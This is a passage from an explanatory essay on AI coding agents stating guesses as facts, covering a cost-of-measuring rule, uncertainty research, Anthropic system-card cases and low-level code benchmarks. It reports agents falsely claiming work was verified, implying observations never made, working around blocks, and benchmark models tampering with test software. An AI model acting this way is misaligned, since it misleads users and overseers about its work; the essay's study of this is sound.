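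The argument also has a gap when applied to agents. Binary grading makes a guess better than "I don't know", but not better than a reliable measurement. If a command raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to nearly 100%, an agent trying to maximize its score should run it. Kalai and colleagues note that binary grading still rewards models with search for guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. But in the log-file example, the measurement would have succeeded and the agent didn't try it. To explain that, the calculation has to include the effort of measuring.

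### When measuring beats guessing

Kalai and colleagues consider only answering and abstaining. The extension of their rule to measuring that follows is the author's own.

Let p be the probability that a guess is wrong, L the loss from using a wrong value instead of the right one, and c the cost of measuring. Suppose for now that the measurement always gives the right value. Guessing has an expected loss of p × L, and measuring costs c, so measuring is better when

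p × L > c.

Suppose a command takes 10 seconds and a wrong offset leads to an hour (3,600 seconds) of debugging. Measuring saves time on average if the guess has more than a 10/3,600 chance of being wrong, or about 0.28%. An agent that is 95% sure should still run the command, because guessing would lose 180 seconds on average. If someone first has to spend half an hour fetching the right circuit board, the threshold rises to about 50%, and it may be sensible to guess and clearly label the guess as an assumption.

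The rule applies to the scoring scheme above. A wrong answer there loses the point a right answer would have earned and also incurs the penalty, so L = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t). Suppose measuring deducts 0.2 points. With t = 0.9, L is 10, and measuring is worthwhile when the guess has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. Under binary grading, L is 1 and the threshold is 20%.

Measurements can also be wrong, for example if the agent compiled the structure for its own laptop instead of the target. If e is the probability of a wrong measurement, the condition becomes (p − e) × L > c. Measuring on the wrong machine gains nothing when the result is no more reliable than the guess.

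The user bears the loss in these examples, but an agent's training may count only part of it. If the tests catch a wrong offset with probability d, measuring improves the agent's expected score only when p × d × L > c. In the 10-second example, a d of 1% would raise the threshold for p from 0.28% to about 28%. Wrong offsets often cause no error message, so d may well be small, and every extra command uses up some of the agent's limited time and steps. An agent could therefore learn to skip a quick check that it is able to run. This is a hypothesis, and the arithmetic alone cannot show that any developer's training works this way.

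### Twenty guesses in one program

A driver or a parser usually depends on many values. If it contains twenty independent guesses and each is 95% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a program used twenty guessed values, each independently 95% likely to be right, it would have at least one wrong value 64% of the time, although the average number of wrong values is only one. For a 95% chance that all twenty are right, each guess would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

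The guesses are often not independent. If all twenty rest on a single assumption, such as a 64-bit target, they may be right or wrong together, in which case there is a 95% chance that all are right and a 5% chance that all are wrong. A mixture of shared and independent errors gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the shared assumption is false and makes every value wrong, and the remaining errors are independent. If each guess is still 95% likely to be right overall, the chance that all twenty are right is about 78%. In theory, exactly one guess could always be wrong, which would make that chance zero. So when each guess is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all twenty are right can be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

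Layout errors probably tend to occur together, because one wrong field size can shift every field after it. These errors take less work to prevent, since one check of the target platform can settle many values. They are also easier to notice, because twenty wrong values stand out more than one. Independent errors are harder to spot, but a short test program can print all twenty offsets in one run. If any wrong value leads to an hour of debugging, twenty independent guesses lead to about 38 minutes of debugging on average, far more than the test program takes.

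Guesses built on earlier guesses are worse. After Gemini invented a class in the astropy session, nothing it built on that class could be right.

### Do models have a usable signal of uncertainty?

To apply the rule, an agent needs some estimate of p. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for one inside ten fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters). They used three sets of questions, including some that had no answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Before a model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know".

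The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the answerable one has the larger difference about 81% of the time (chance is 50%). Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and later ones counteracted them, often too weakly to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. However, an AUROC of 0.811 is also consistent with the signal being too weak for many questions. Their stronger evidence is a small separate classifier that they trained on the activity of these components. It chose whether to answer or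 abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did, so the models had information that they were not using.

Something similar holds for code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis (Klassert, 2026), trained small classifiers on the hidden states (the numbers a network computes internally as it writes) of four open-weight models. The classifiers predicted whether a finished program was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on a benchmark of algorithmic problems. For programs already known to be wrong, the best version ranked a faulty line among the three most likely 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder without knowing whether the program was wrong, and performance also dropped on real software projects. These weaker results are the relevant ones here, because a guessed offset is one number on one line of a real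 project. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial agents do not have.

Users therefore have to rely on what a model writes about its confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' stated confidence only partly matched the probabilities they assigned to their words, and evidence that training on human feedback can make their language more overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

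#### Evidence from terminal sessions

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an agent's daily work. It uses grid puzzles, chess positions and terminal sessions in which software could determine the true state. The terminal part has 529 questions about records of 132 sessions on 110 software tasks, including kernel builds. The models read up to 60,000 characters of terminal output per question. About a fifth of the questions could not be answered from the output, and the correct response to those was "cannot determine". The table gives the share of wrong answers.

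| Model | All questions | Value visible in the output | Value impossible to determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 35.2% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.5% | 57.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread a value that was in the output, but when a question had no definite answer, it gave one anyway nearly a quarter of the time. Its error rate on comparable questions in the grid puzzles was only 0.1%. Long and messy terminal records seem to make it harder for the model to notice that something is missing.

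The comparison between models is less reliable because the first three in the table could use about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, while the other two had only 256 tokens for their answers. The models also could not run commands in this test, so it measures how often they say information is missing, not how often they would look for it. In a separate experiment with the grid puzzles, Liu and colleagues had models move through the grid themselves while answering questions. For some reasoning models, this reduced errors by up to 13.2% compared with reading a record of the same moves, though errors sometimes increased on tasks that required long memory.

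Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models are worse than other models at declining unanswerable questions. In the terminal results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate in every category as it reasoned longer, and its overall accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5 also improved overall, but on unanswerable questions it did worse at the low, medium and highest reasoning settings than with no reasoning, and better only at the second-highest.

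### Written notices against direct observation

Agents often find offsets in comments and README files, some of them out of date. Liu and colleagues tested a similar problem by placing signposts and notice boards in their grid puzzles. When a notice contradicted what the model could see, the correct answer was the one based on what it saw, but even strong models partly relied on a false signpost. In another puzzle, a river carried objects along, and models repeated the positions from an old notice instead of working out where the objects were now.

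The effect was smaller and less consistent in the chess test. Liu and colleagues showed each model the correct board, with or without a one-line description that had two pieces swapped. The false description raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%, but GPT-4o's fell from 62.9% to 57.8%.

Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 answered wrongly 42.0% of the time with an *accurate* notice and 28.4% of the time without it. The researchers suggest that even correct written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning about cause and effect. A true comment about one field might similarly distract an agent from working out the next field, though notices in a puzzle are only a rough stand-in for source code.

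An agent should not ignore comments, since many are correct and they are quick to read. It can treat a number in a comment like one of its own guesses and measure if p × L is greater than c. The same rule applies to numbers the agent left in a file during an earlier session.

### Guesses or confabulations?

Researchers and commentators disagree about what to call these errors. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of their paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Both assume the model has some usable sign that it is unsure.

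Other commentators prefer the term confabulation, which in psychology means producing false memories or explanations without intending to deceive or noticing that they are false. Supporters of this term point out that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when a person is equally convinced of both. Similarly, a model may be unable to act on its uncertainty even if a classifier can detect that uncertainty in its hidden states.

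The evidence is mixed on whether these errors are guesses or confabulations. Models that learned to say "I don't know" for a reward must have had some signal to learn from, which favours guessing. Hu and colleagues' results fit confabulation better, because a model that knows both relevant facts and still picks the wrong scientist is not guessing for lack of knowledge. Different errors may well have different causes, and a reader can't tell which cause produced a bare "12" in a transcript.

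The right remedy depends on whether the agent is guessing or confabulating. If it is guessing, it will probably measure more often when its instructions state a high penalty for wrong values or when measuring becomes easier. If it is confabulating, it has no sign that its answer is likely to be wrong, so neither change would help much, and asking "are you sure?" could produce another confident answer. A check that runs regardless of the agent's confidence can catch the wrong offset in both cases.

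## How often do agents state guesses as facts in daily work?

Researchers who test models with puzzles and question sets already have the right answers, but in ordinary work nobody marks the answers, so a wrong guess may never be noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, covers a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version within the company. In 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact.

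### How Anthropic counted

Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts using two prompts, one for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and the other for mistakes that a competent employee would not make and that would surprise or concern colleagues. Anthropic then clustered the issues and published the sizes of five clusters, with an example from each. The counts in the table are Anthropic's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

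| Cluster | Count | Share of 886 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | 3.4–6.2% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% | 1.1–2.9% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% | 0.5–1.9% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.2% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.0% |

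The last column allows for chance in which uses were sampled, assuming the 886 were drawn at random, which Anthropic does not claim.

Unverified guesses came up in about one use in 22, more often than the other four problems combined. They outnumbered invented details by almost 14 to 1, so a safeguard that looks only for fabricated evidence would miss most of them. The boundaries between clusters are loose, though. Anthropic labeled each published example, and the labels on its example of work wrongly reported as verified include "skipped cheap verification". If the other 15 cases in that cluster were similar, the label would apply to 57 cases, or 6.4% of uses.

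### A release that looked healthy

In Anthropic's example from the largest cluster, a user had just launched a change to a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched the logs for one error name, found nothing, and reported that about the first six minutes looked healthy, with no movement in errors. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. By the time Claude corrected itself, 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

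Claude then estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was about a million. Requests that hung until the user gave up or a one-hour limit ended them never produced the log entry that Claude was counting, so its count left out the worst cases. Claude also blamed the release for a third type of error. When the user questioned this, Claude compared the times and found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release. It had copied the claim from a subagent, whose own note placed the alert before the release.

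Claude had searched for one kind of error in the last ten minutes and found none, but in its first report it told the user that there were no errors. An agent would make the same mistake if it read a sensible `id` from the five-field structure and declared all the offsets correct.

### Tests that never ran

In one of the 16 cases of work wrongly reported as done or verified, a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report after changes to the workflow that produces it. Claude checked the data types and the connections between the steps, and simulated the lists of permitted operations. It was also supposed to run the workflow but did not. It told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end" and should work. The user ran it immediately and got an error. Claude then acknowledged that it had a verification procedure available and that a real run would have caught the failure.

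Claude did run the checks, and they may well have passed for good reason. But they covered the workflow's description, and the failure appeared only during execution. A wrong offset can likewise pass a type check.

In one of the three cases of invented details, Claude was helping a user look for bugs in a feature that stores login credentials. It suspected two stores might contain credentials with the same name and opened a test session to find out what would happen, but did nothing in it. Its report still described the system's choice between the two as "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. When the user asked for proof, Claude checked the session record and found no events. It admitted its wording implied an observation that nobody had made.

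This is harder for a user to catch than the revenue report, because an existing test session looks like evidence of a test, and the collision might be real.

### Two contradictory answers and one test

Two months earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a disagreement that a single API request could have prevented. A user and the model were simplifying the software around an agent. Whenever a background task finished, the software added the result to the conversation as a user message, followed by a dummy assistant reply, "Acknowledged." The user wanted to know whether the dummy reply was necessary, which it would be if Anthropic's API rejected two user messages in a row.

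The model searched the code and found the two lines that added the messages. It then answered that the dummy reply was unnecessary, since both Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces accept consecutive user messages. It suggested that the reply was there to help with caching, which avoids processing the same text again, and explained in detail how this would work, though nothing it had found in the code showed that this was the reason.

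In its next answer, the model withdrew the caching explanation and reversed its position, stating that Anthropic's interface requires user and assistant messages to alternate and returns an error otherwise. Its reasoning before this answer included "Let me check", but it did not open any documentation or send a request. It recalled an outdated sentence from Anthropic's documentation.

The user asked the model to test the claim. The model sent two consecutive user messages, one asking it to say A and the other to say B, first through a library and then directly to the interface. Both requests succeeded, and the reply contained both letters. The model then said it had been wrong "on all counts", which was another overstatement because its first answer about the interface had been right.

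Of the published cases, this one most closely resembles using a remembered offset from a different build. The model also replaced a correct answer with a wrong one while claiming to correct itself, which shows that a revision made without a measurement is little evidence that the new answer is right.

### A subagent's guess

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case in which a caveat did not reach the user. A researcher asked Claude to load a dataset of conversations and build a viewer for it. One line of the README attributed the conversations to Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researcher doubted this and asked where Claude had seen it, Claude admitted that its only source was that line. Claude had also copied the model's name from it into every row of its own table, so the table looked like independent confirmation.

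The researcher suggested sending a subagent to investigate the run that had produced the data. The subagent reported that it could not identify the model from the run's identifier and guessed that it was Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's reasoning shows that it intended to verify the two most important facts before changing anything. But it checked only a code name and the text of a report, neither of which established whether the subagent had found the right run. Claude then told the researcher that the model was Opus 4.7 and added, "I verified this myself."

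A colleague who had generated the dataset confirmed that the conversations came from Haiku 4.5, as the README had stated. The investigation had therefore replaced a correct claim with a wrong one that sounded more reliable. The README line was easy to recognise as hearsay, but nothing in Claude's statement showed the researcher that the subagent had failed.

Anthropic labels this case fabrication rather than skipped verification, which fits because the agent's report of a check was false. A more careful agent would have relayed the subagent's message that the run could not be traced and that Opus 4.7 was a guess. The researcher would still have needed to ask the colleague, but would have known that the question was open.

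### What 41 out of 886 measures

Anthropic chose its published examples partly for their severity, and also for how representative, varied and understandable they were. The examples are therefore an unreliable guide to the typical case. This selection does not affect the count of 41, which comes from the whole sample, but the count has other weaknesses.

The first is the use of a model to find the issues. If a fraction a of the flagged cases are genuine and Claude finds a fraction b of all genuine cases, then

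true number = 41 × a / b.

If 90% of the flags were right but Claude found only half of the genuine cases, the true number would be about 74, or 8.3% of the uses. If 70% of the flags were right and Claude found 90% of the genuine cases, it would be about 32, or 3.6%. Anthropic reports neither rate. A reader who shares the author's false belief does not notice the error, which is a particular risk when one Claude model reviews another. In the Mythos Preview case, a reviewer that remembered the old rule about alternating messages might have accepted the second answer.

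The prompts were also limited to problems, a narrower category than unverified assertions. An agent that guesses an offset correctly has still stated a guess as fact, but its transcript contains nothing that a colleague would find alarming. Wrong guesses can also be missed. The mistakes in the release, revenue and credentials cases came to light later in the session through an incident, a failed run or a sceptical user. Without such an event, the reviewer would have had to notice from the transcript alone that a claim had no support. The 4.6% figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often the model made an unverified assertion of any kind, though the size of the error is unknown.

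The denominator matters as well. It consists of uses, and one use can contain hundreds of claims. The release session ran to at least 482 turns. Suppose each session contains k claims, and each claim has the same independent chance r of being a guess that the reviewer flags. The share of sessions with at least one flag is then

1 − (1 − r)^k.

With 50 claims per session, a share of 4.6% corresponds to an r of about 0.1%, or roughly one claim in a thousand. Unsupported claims are surely spread less evenly than that, since the release session alone contained several. The rate per session will matter more to someone who works with an agent all day. At 4.6%, a person who starts 15 such sessions has about an even chance of encountering at least one flagged guess. Yang and colleagues, whose study of work reports supplied several earlier examples, classified individual claims rather than sessions,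 so their percentages cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

It is also unclear whether the 41 are sessions or issues. Anthropic writes the figure as 41/886, which suggests sessions, but calls the clusters groups of issues. If one session could contribute two issues, fewer than 41 sessions may have been affected.

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to assess, among other things, whether the model can replace the company's researchers, and it collected these cases to support its judgement that the model cannot yet do so. That gives the company a reason to look hard for embarrassing failures and publish them, though it also has a reason to publish fewer because it sells the model. The transcripts are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

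The same document also describes sessions that were chosen without searching for failures. To show what employees typically experience, Anthropic scored other transcripts for the value of the work and picked sessions near the middle of the range. In one, an engineer had Claude translate a set of test prompts into six languages. The translation worked, but Claude said that night's run had verified its code when it had changed the code after the run, and the user had to press it to run the final version. In another, Claude was working on a method for steering a model's behaviour when it rigorously checked a piece of documentation in the code and found it inaccurate. Claude can therefore either skip checks or do them carefully in ordinary sessions.

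### Other models

Anthropic's other system cards from 2026 describe similar behaviour, but only the one for Mythos 5 has counts.

| Model | Material | How Anthropic found the cases | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Internal reports of problems, number not given | Claude searched the reports and people vetted the examples | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 5,600 sessions | Manual flagging | None |
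| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 886 uses | Claude searched the transcripts with two prompts | Five clusters |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | No collection of cases from daily work | – | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Internal use, amount not given | Not described | None |

The material for Opus 4.8 covered 5,600 sessions and was over six times as large as the Mythos 5 sample. If guesses had been as common in it as in that sample, about 260 sessions would have contained one. Two of the five examples Anthropic printed are labeled as skipped verification. In one, Claude added a display of the selected dictation language to an app but left out the screens for its coding tool because it assumed they had no language setting. When the user asked why, Claude looked and found one. In the other, Claude kept proposing a function that could not solve the user's problem. The user told it to read the source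 code, which showed that the function needed the information they were trying to obtain. Claude agreed but then proposed the function again.

This last case suggests that a correction may not last through a session. Claude went back to the plausible answer even after making the observation. An agent that has measured an offset of 16 might likewise write 12 again later in the session.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no comparable list, but it describes cases during training in which the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. A model that abstains less often can give more correct answers and also more false ones. Separate tests of overconfidence and careless investigation belong with the evidence on tool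 use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the main problems the company saw in daily use but quotes no examples. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", though "often" could mean 2% of sessions or 20%. The model also overstates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. Anthropic considers these weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models, and in automated tests Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

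It is reasonable to conclude that the behaviour persisted in Anthropic's models from April to September 2026, but it is unclear whether it became rarer, because the methods changed from card to card. A manual search of 5,600 sessions could easily find a different fraction of the cases from an automated search of 886. Even with a fixed method, Anthropic would need about 980 sessions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4.6% to 2.3% at the usual 5% significance level.

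Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, and they listed verification among its major weaknesses. The company wrote that such problems had been known for months, that several full-time staff were working on them, and that it did not expect better prompting or more persistent feedback to solve them in general. The sample is small, but the employees' reports come from using the model and don't rely on a model to flag problems.

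### How much of this was low-level work?

Very little of the published material is about memory layouts, and none of it is about a guessed offset. Anthropic chose mostly engineering examples for Mythos 5, but they involve log searches, workflows and code reviews.

Two sessions with Mythos Preview involved work closer to the hardware. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to a different kind of chip. The model had read the low-level program's source but had not checked which approach the production models used, and the tutorial's central argument turned out to be irrelevant to them. It also made a technical claim that it withdrew as soon as the user asked for the reason. The user requested a triple-check, which found four more errors, including a basic function that did not exist and a diagram with the processing stages in the wrong order. Later the model mistook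 a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. Anthropic notes that the model could reach the right answer once someone asked, but did not verify its claims before writing them down.

In the other session, the model took plenty of measurements while speeding up a piece of code. At the end it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds, 1.4% lower, as a new best. Every number came from a real run, so the model wasn't guessing, but a user who read only the record would have overestimated the result. Offsets are harder to misreport in this way because they don't fluctuate between runs of the same build.

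The rate for low-level work could be higher or lower than 4.6%. Programmers who work with binary data often print sizes and offsets, and a model may have learned the habit from them. On the other hand, users discovered many of the errors above because a program failed or a statement sounded odd, and a wrong offset often produces neither sign. If an agent guessed an offset and the session ended there, the transcript would look like a success, and the user and the reviewing model would have little reason to flag the guess.

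## How reliable are agents on low-level code, binaries and hardware?

Anthropic's published sessions contain almost no work on memory layouts, but other researchers have tested models on C code, GPU programs, compiled binaries and firmware. These tasks often depend on exact offsets or register addresses, but none of the studies appears to count guessed offsets as a separate class of error, and a low score can have many other causes.

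Suppose an agent writes a parser for a log file and reads a record's length from byte 12 instead of byte 16. The offset is wrong, but the rest of the code may be correct. Another agent reads the length from the right offset but makes a reasoning mistake and subtracts the size of the record's header twice. Both parsers fail the same test, and the failure doesn't show whether either agent measured, remembered or guessed the offset.

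### Optimizing C and C++ code

Developers often speed up Python libraries by rewriting slow parts in C, C++ or Cython, a Python-like language that compiles to C. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 optimizations by expert developers from 10 open-source projects, including the numerical library NumPy. For each one, an agent gets the code from before the change, a build script and a speed test. Its patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup.

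OpenAI's o4-mini, given ten attempts per task, succeeded at least once on 21.4% of the 42 tasks that needed only Python, but on 4.0% of the 60 that involved other languages. Claude 4.0, the best of the six models, succeeded on fewer than 5% of all tasks on a single attempt.

Many of the failed patches were correct but too slow. If speed is ignored, 70% of Claude 4.0's patches were correct, as were 45% of o4-mini's. The gap between languages may also partly reflect task difficulty, because developers tend to turn to C when simpler changes in Python are not enough. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini descriptions of the developers' solutions, including which files to change, it still succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt, so not knowing what to do was only part of its problem.

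The researchers used a language model to help classify the failures. In many of them, the agent avoided low-level code. o4-mini edited no C or C++ files in 40% of the cases where the developer had changed them. In one task it scrolled through NumPy's C code and then overrode the function in Python.

Two examples from Claude 3.5's work on Pillow, an image-processing library, are closer to a guessed offset. In the first, the model got the pointer arithmetic wrong in code that processes several values at once, and the program crashed. The address was wrong, but the crash doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In the second, the model tried to speed up the library by adding a compiler optimization flag, although Pillow already uses optimized builds by default. The model could have found this in the build configuration, so this case looks more like a skipped check. Shetty and colleagues attribute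 it to a misunderstanding of how real projects configure builds. They do not count how many failures were of either kind.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2025, the GSO (2025) team reported in an update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*, a collection of benchmark results, lists single-attempt scores of 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. The list does not break scores down by language, so it is unclear whether the gap between Python and C has narrowed. Some of the successes may not be genuine. The GSO leaderboard now has a "hack-adjusted" column because the team found that top models sometimes stored results for reuse or tampered with the test software.

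### Errors in GPU programs

A GPU program, called a kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel), usually runs as many threads that execute the same code. Each thread uses its own number to calculate which part of the data to work on. A mistake in this calculation can produce wrong results without stopping the program.

*CUDABench* (2026) tests whether models can write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs. At the level with the least guidance, the model receives only the name of the task and the input and output formats. About 47% of the kernels DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote at this level gave wrong results and 3.6% failed to compile, so compiler errors would have revealed only about one in 14 of these failures.

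*CUDABench* attributes the failures to a lack of specialist knowledge. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) manually examined errors in code that describes digital circuits and found that most also came from insufficient domain knowledge, rather than from limits in the models' reasoning. These findings are relevant to offsets because a model that lacks a fact has to look it up or guess. But the missing knowledge could also be a formula or a design convention, which, unlike an offset, a compiler can't print.

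The available error classifications do not count wrong offsets separately. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging CUDA programs, sorts each attempt into one of eight categories by what happened when the program was built and run. A wrong offset counts as an illegal memory access if the address is outside the memory the program may use. If the address is inside, the program runs and the mistake counts as a functional error, along with wrong formulas and every other mistake that changes the output. Adding the two categories would greatly overstate the number of wrong offsets.

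*Kaizen* (2026) classifies errors by their cause. It tested three small, older models on translating CUDA kernels into OpenMP, another system for parallel programs, and compared each translation's output with the original's. Across 16 applications, it found six categories of error that the compiler did not catch and that gave wrong results only for certain inputs. In one example, the translation collapsed a two-dimensional grid of threads into a single index.

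Suppose a table has 100 items per row. The item in row 2 and column 3, counting from zero, is at position 2 × 100 + 3 = 203. If a translated program used only the column number, it would read position 3 instead. The mistake is in the calculation. The row length and the size of each item may both be correct, so measuring them would not reveal it.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) includes examples of the opposite problem, where the structure of the code is right but a number is wrong. Nine of its 24 kernels contained deliberate errors modelled on known mistakes. One left out a factor of 0.5, and another used the wrong slope in a standard function. Because the researchers planted these errors, the study can't show how often models make them.

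Published scores may miss some of these errors because many benchmarks test a kernel on only a few random inputs of one fixed size. KernelBench, for example, uses five inputs. A kernel that assumes a certain block size can pass at the tested size and fail at others. *CuTeGen* (2026), which describes an agent system that writes and repairs GPU kernels, lists mismatched data layouts and inconsistent block dimensions among the small errors that can go unnoticed.

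### Recovering structures from compiled programs

Compilers usually leave names and type information out of a finished program, or developers remove them later. Engineers who need to document or test such a program have to reconstruct its data structures from the machine code. For example, an instruction may show that the program reads eight bytes at offset 16, but not what those bytes mean.

In *LOHRE*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reconstruct these structures correctly, the closest result to an error rate for memory layouts. They used two datasets. The first, RealType, contains programs with known structures, compiled with GCC at four optimization levels. The second contains 4,280 functions from 33 Windows 11 components. The researchers worked out the correct layouts for the second set from Microsoft's debug files and documentation, then checked them against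 the machine code. The scoring software matched fields by offset and width, then compared the structure's size and the types of its fields, including nested ones.

| System | RealType, average | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 13.85% | 2.2% |
| ReSym | 23.40% | 13.3% |
| LOHRE | 57.85% | 35.6% |

Idioms and ReSym use models trained for this kind of work. LOHRE uses a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tests its proposed layouts by running parts of the program. Jiang and colleagues also gave LOHRE's tools to two general-purpose agents and tested the agents on RealType at the highest optimization level. LOHRE scored 56.1%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.1%, and an agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 21.6%.

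Claude Code scored 40.1%, so it got about six in ten structures wrong even though it could run the code. The error rate for individual fields was probably much lower. If every structure had five fields and the errors were independent, that score would mean about 83% of the fields were right. This is only a rough guide, because real structures vary in size and their errors are often linked.

#### Right offsets in the wrong structure

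Jiang and colleagues give an example that clearly shows the difference between wrong values and wrong reasoning. The original structure was a hash table, which stores items so that a program can find them quickly. ReSym recognised it as a hash table but missed one field, while Idioms mistook it for a tree. The table shows the offsets that the declarations printed in the paper would give on a 64-bit system.

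| Original field | Correct offset | ReSym | Idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of items | 4 | 4 | Missing |
| Pointer to the data | 8 | Missing | 8 |
| Pointer to the hashing function | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Pointer to the comparison function | 24 | 16 | 24 |

ReSym correctly identified the structure's purpose but left out a field, which put both function pointers at the wrong offsets. A program using its layout would try to call data as if it were a function. Idioms got the purpose wrong and invented extra structures for the tree's nodes, but it put all four of its main fields at the correct offsets. It left out a field that the function never used, and padding filled the gap.

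The layout from Idioms would be more useful to an engineer who only wanted to read the data pointer, and ReSym's to someone trying to understand the program. Both get the same score if the complete structure has to match, because both differ from the original.

A layout can also have the right offsets but the wrong type for a field. An eight-byte field, for instance, might hold an address or a large integer. In the hash-table example, LOHRE initially considered both types for the field at offset 8, then ran the function with each to determine which was correct.

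#### What the machine code cannot show

Some parts of a layout can't be recovered from the program. If no function reads a field in the middle of a structure, the neighbouring fields may reveal a gap but not what it contains. If the unused fields are at the end, even the structure's full size may be impossible to determine. The agent can then only guess or say that the answer is unknown. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would be wrong when it has the source code and a compiler, as the agent in the log-file example did.

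The Windows results are more relevant to remembered layouts. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model may propose an outdated layout because Microsoft changes internal structures between releases, but they do not count how often this happened. Other reasons for the lower Windows scores include larger structures, rarely used fields and evidence spread over many functions. But when LOHRE could not run the code, it got only 9.2% of the Windows structures right, so the model's memory and its reading of the code were rarely enough.

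*From Heuristics to Transformers* (2026), a survey of methods for recovering types, reports that earlier neural networks often replaced every number in the machine code with the same placeholder, so they could not distinguish offset 8 from offset 2,048. According to the survey, current models can often recognise a pointer to a structure but still largely cannot work out its nested fields and their offsets. LOHRE's result of 57.85% suggests that this judgement is too pessimistic for agents that can test their proposals, though the judgement fits the two specialised systems better.

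### Firmware and register addresses

Firmware runs directly on a device, often on a small processor called a microcontroller. To use a sensor or display, it may need register addresses and settings from the manufacturer's datasheet. Libraries can handle these details, but an agent still has to choose the right library and use it correctly.

In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware tasks with four microcontrollers and 41 types of attached components. Each agent received a task description, a wiring table and the build tools, and had to find any additional libraries itself. The researchers then ran the firmware in a simulator, changed inputs such as the temperature and checked whether the hardware responded correctly at set times.

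When the agents could compile their firmware but not run it, 99.7% of the 4,784 attempts compiled. Of those, 19.9% failed in the simulator. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst.

Agents did worse when they had to handle more of the hardware details. Arduino, a beginner-friendly programming framework, hides many of these details. On the same microcontrollers, the average pass rate was 9.2 percentage points lower with the ESP-IDF framework than with Arduino, and 12.3 points lower with Zephyr. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to explicit register settings, hardware description files and more complicated programming interfaces. Only the first clearly concerns register values, so wrong values may explain only part of the gap.

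In one task, an agent had to switch a sensor between ultraviolet and visible light. It wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and always reported zero. Zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors, so the output looked believable, as did the misread `value` in the five-field structure.

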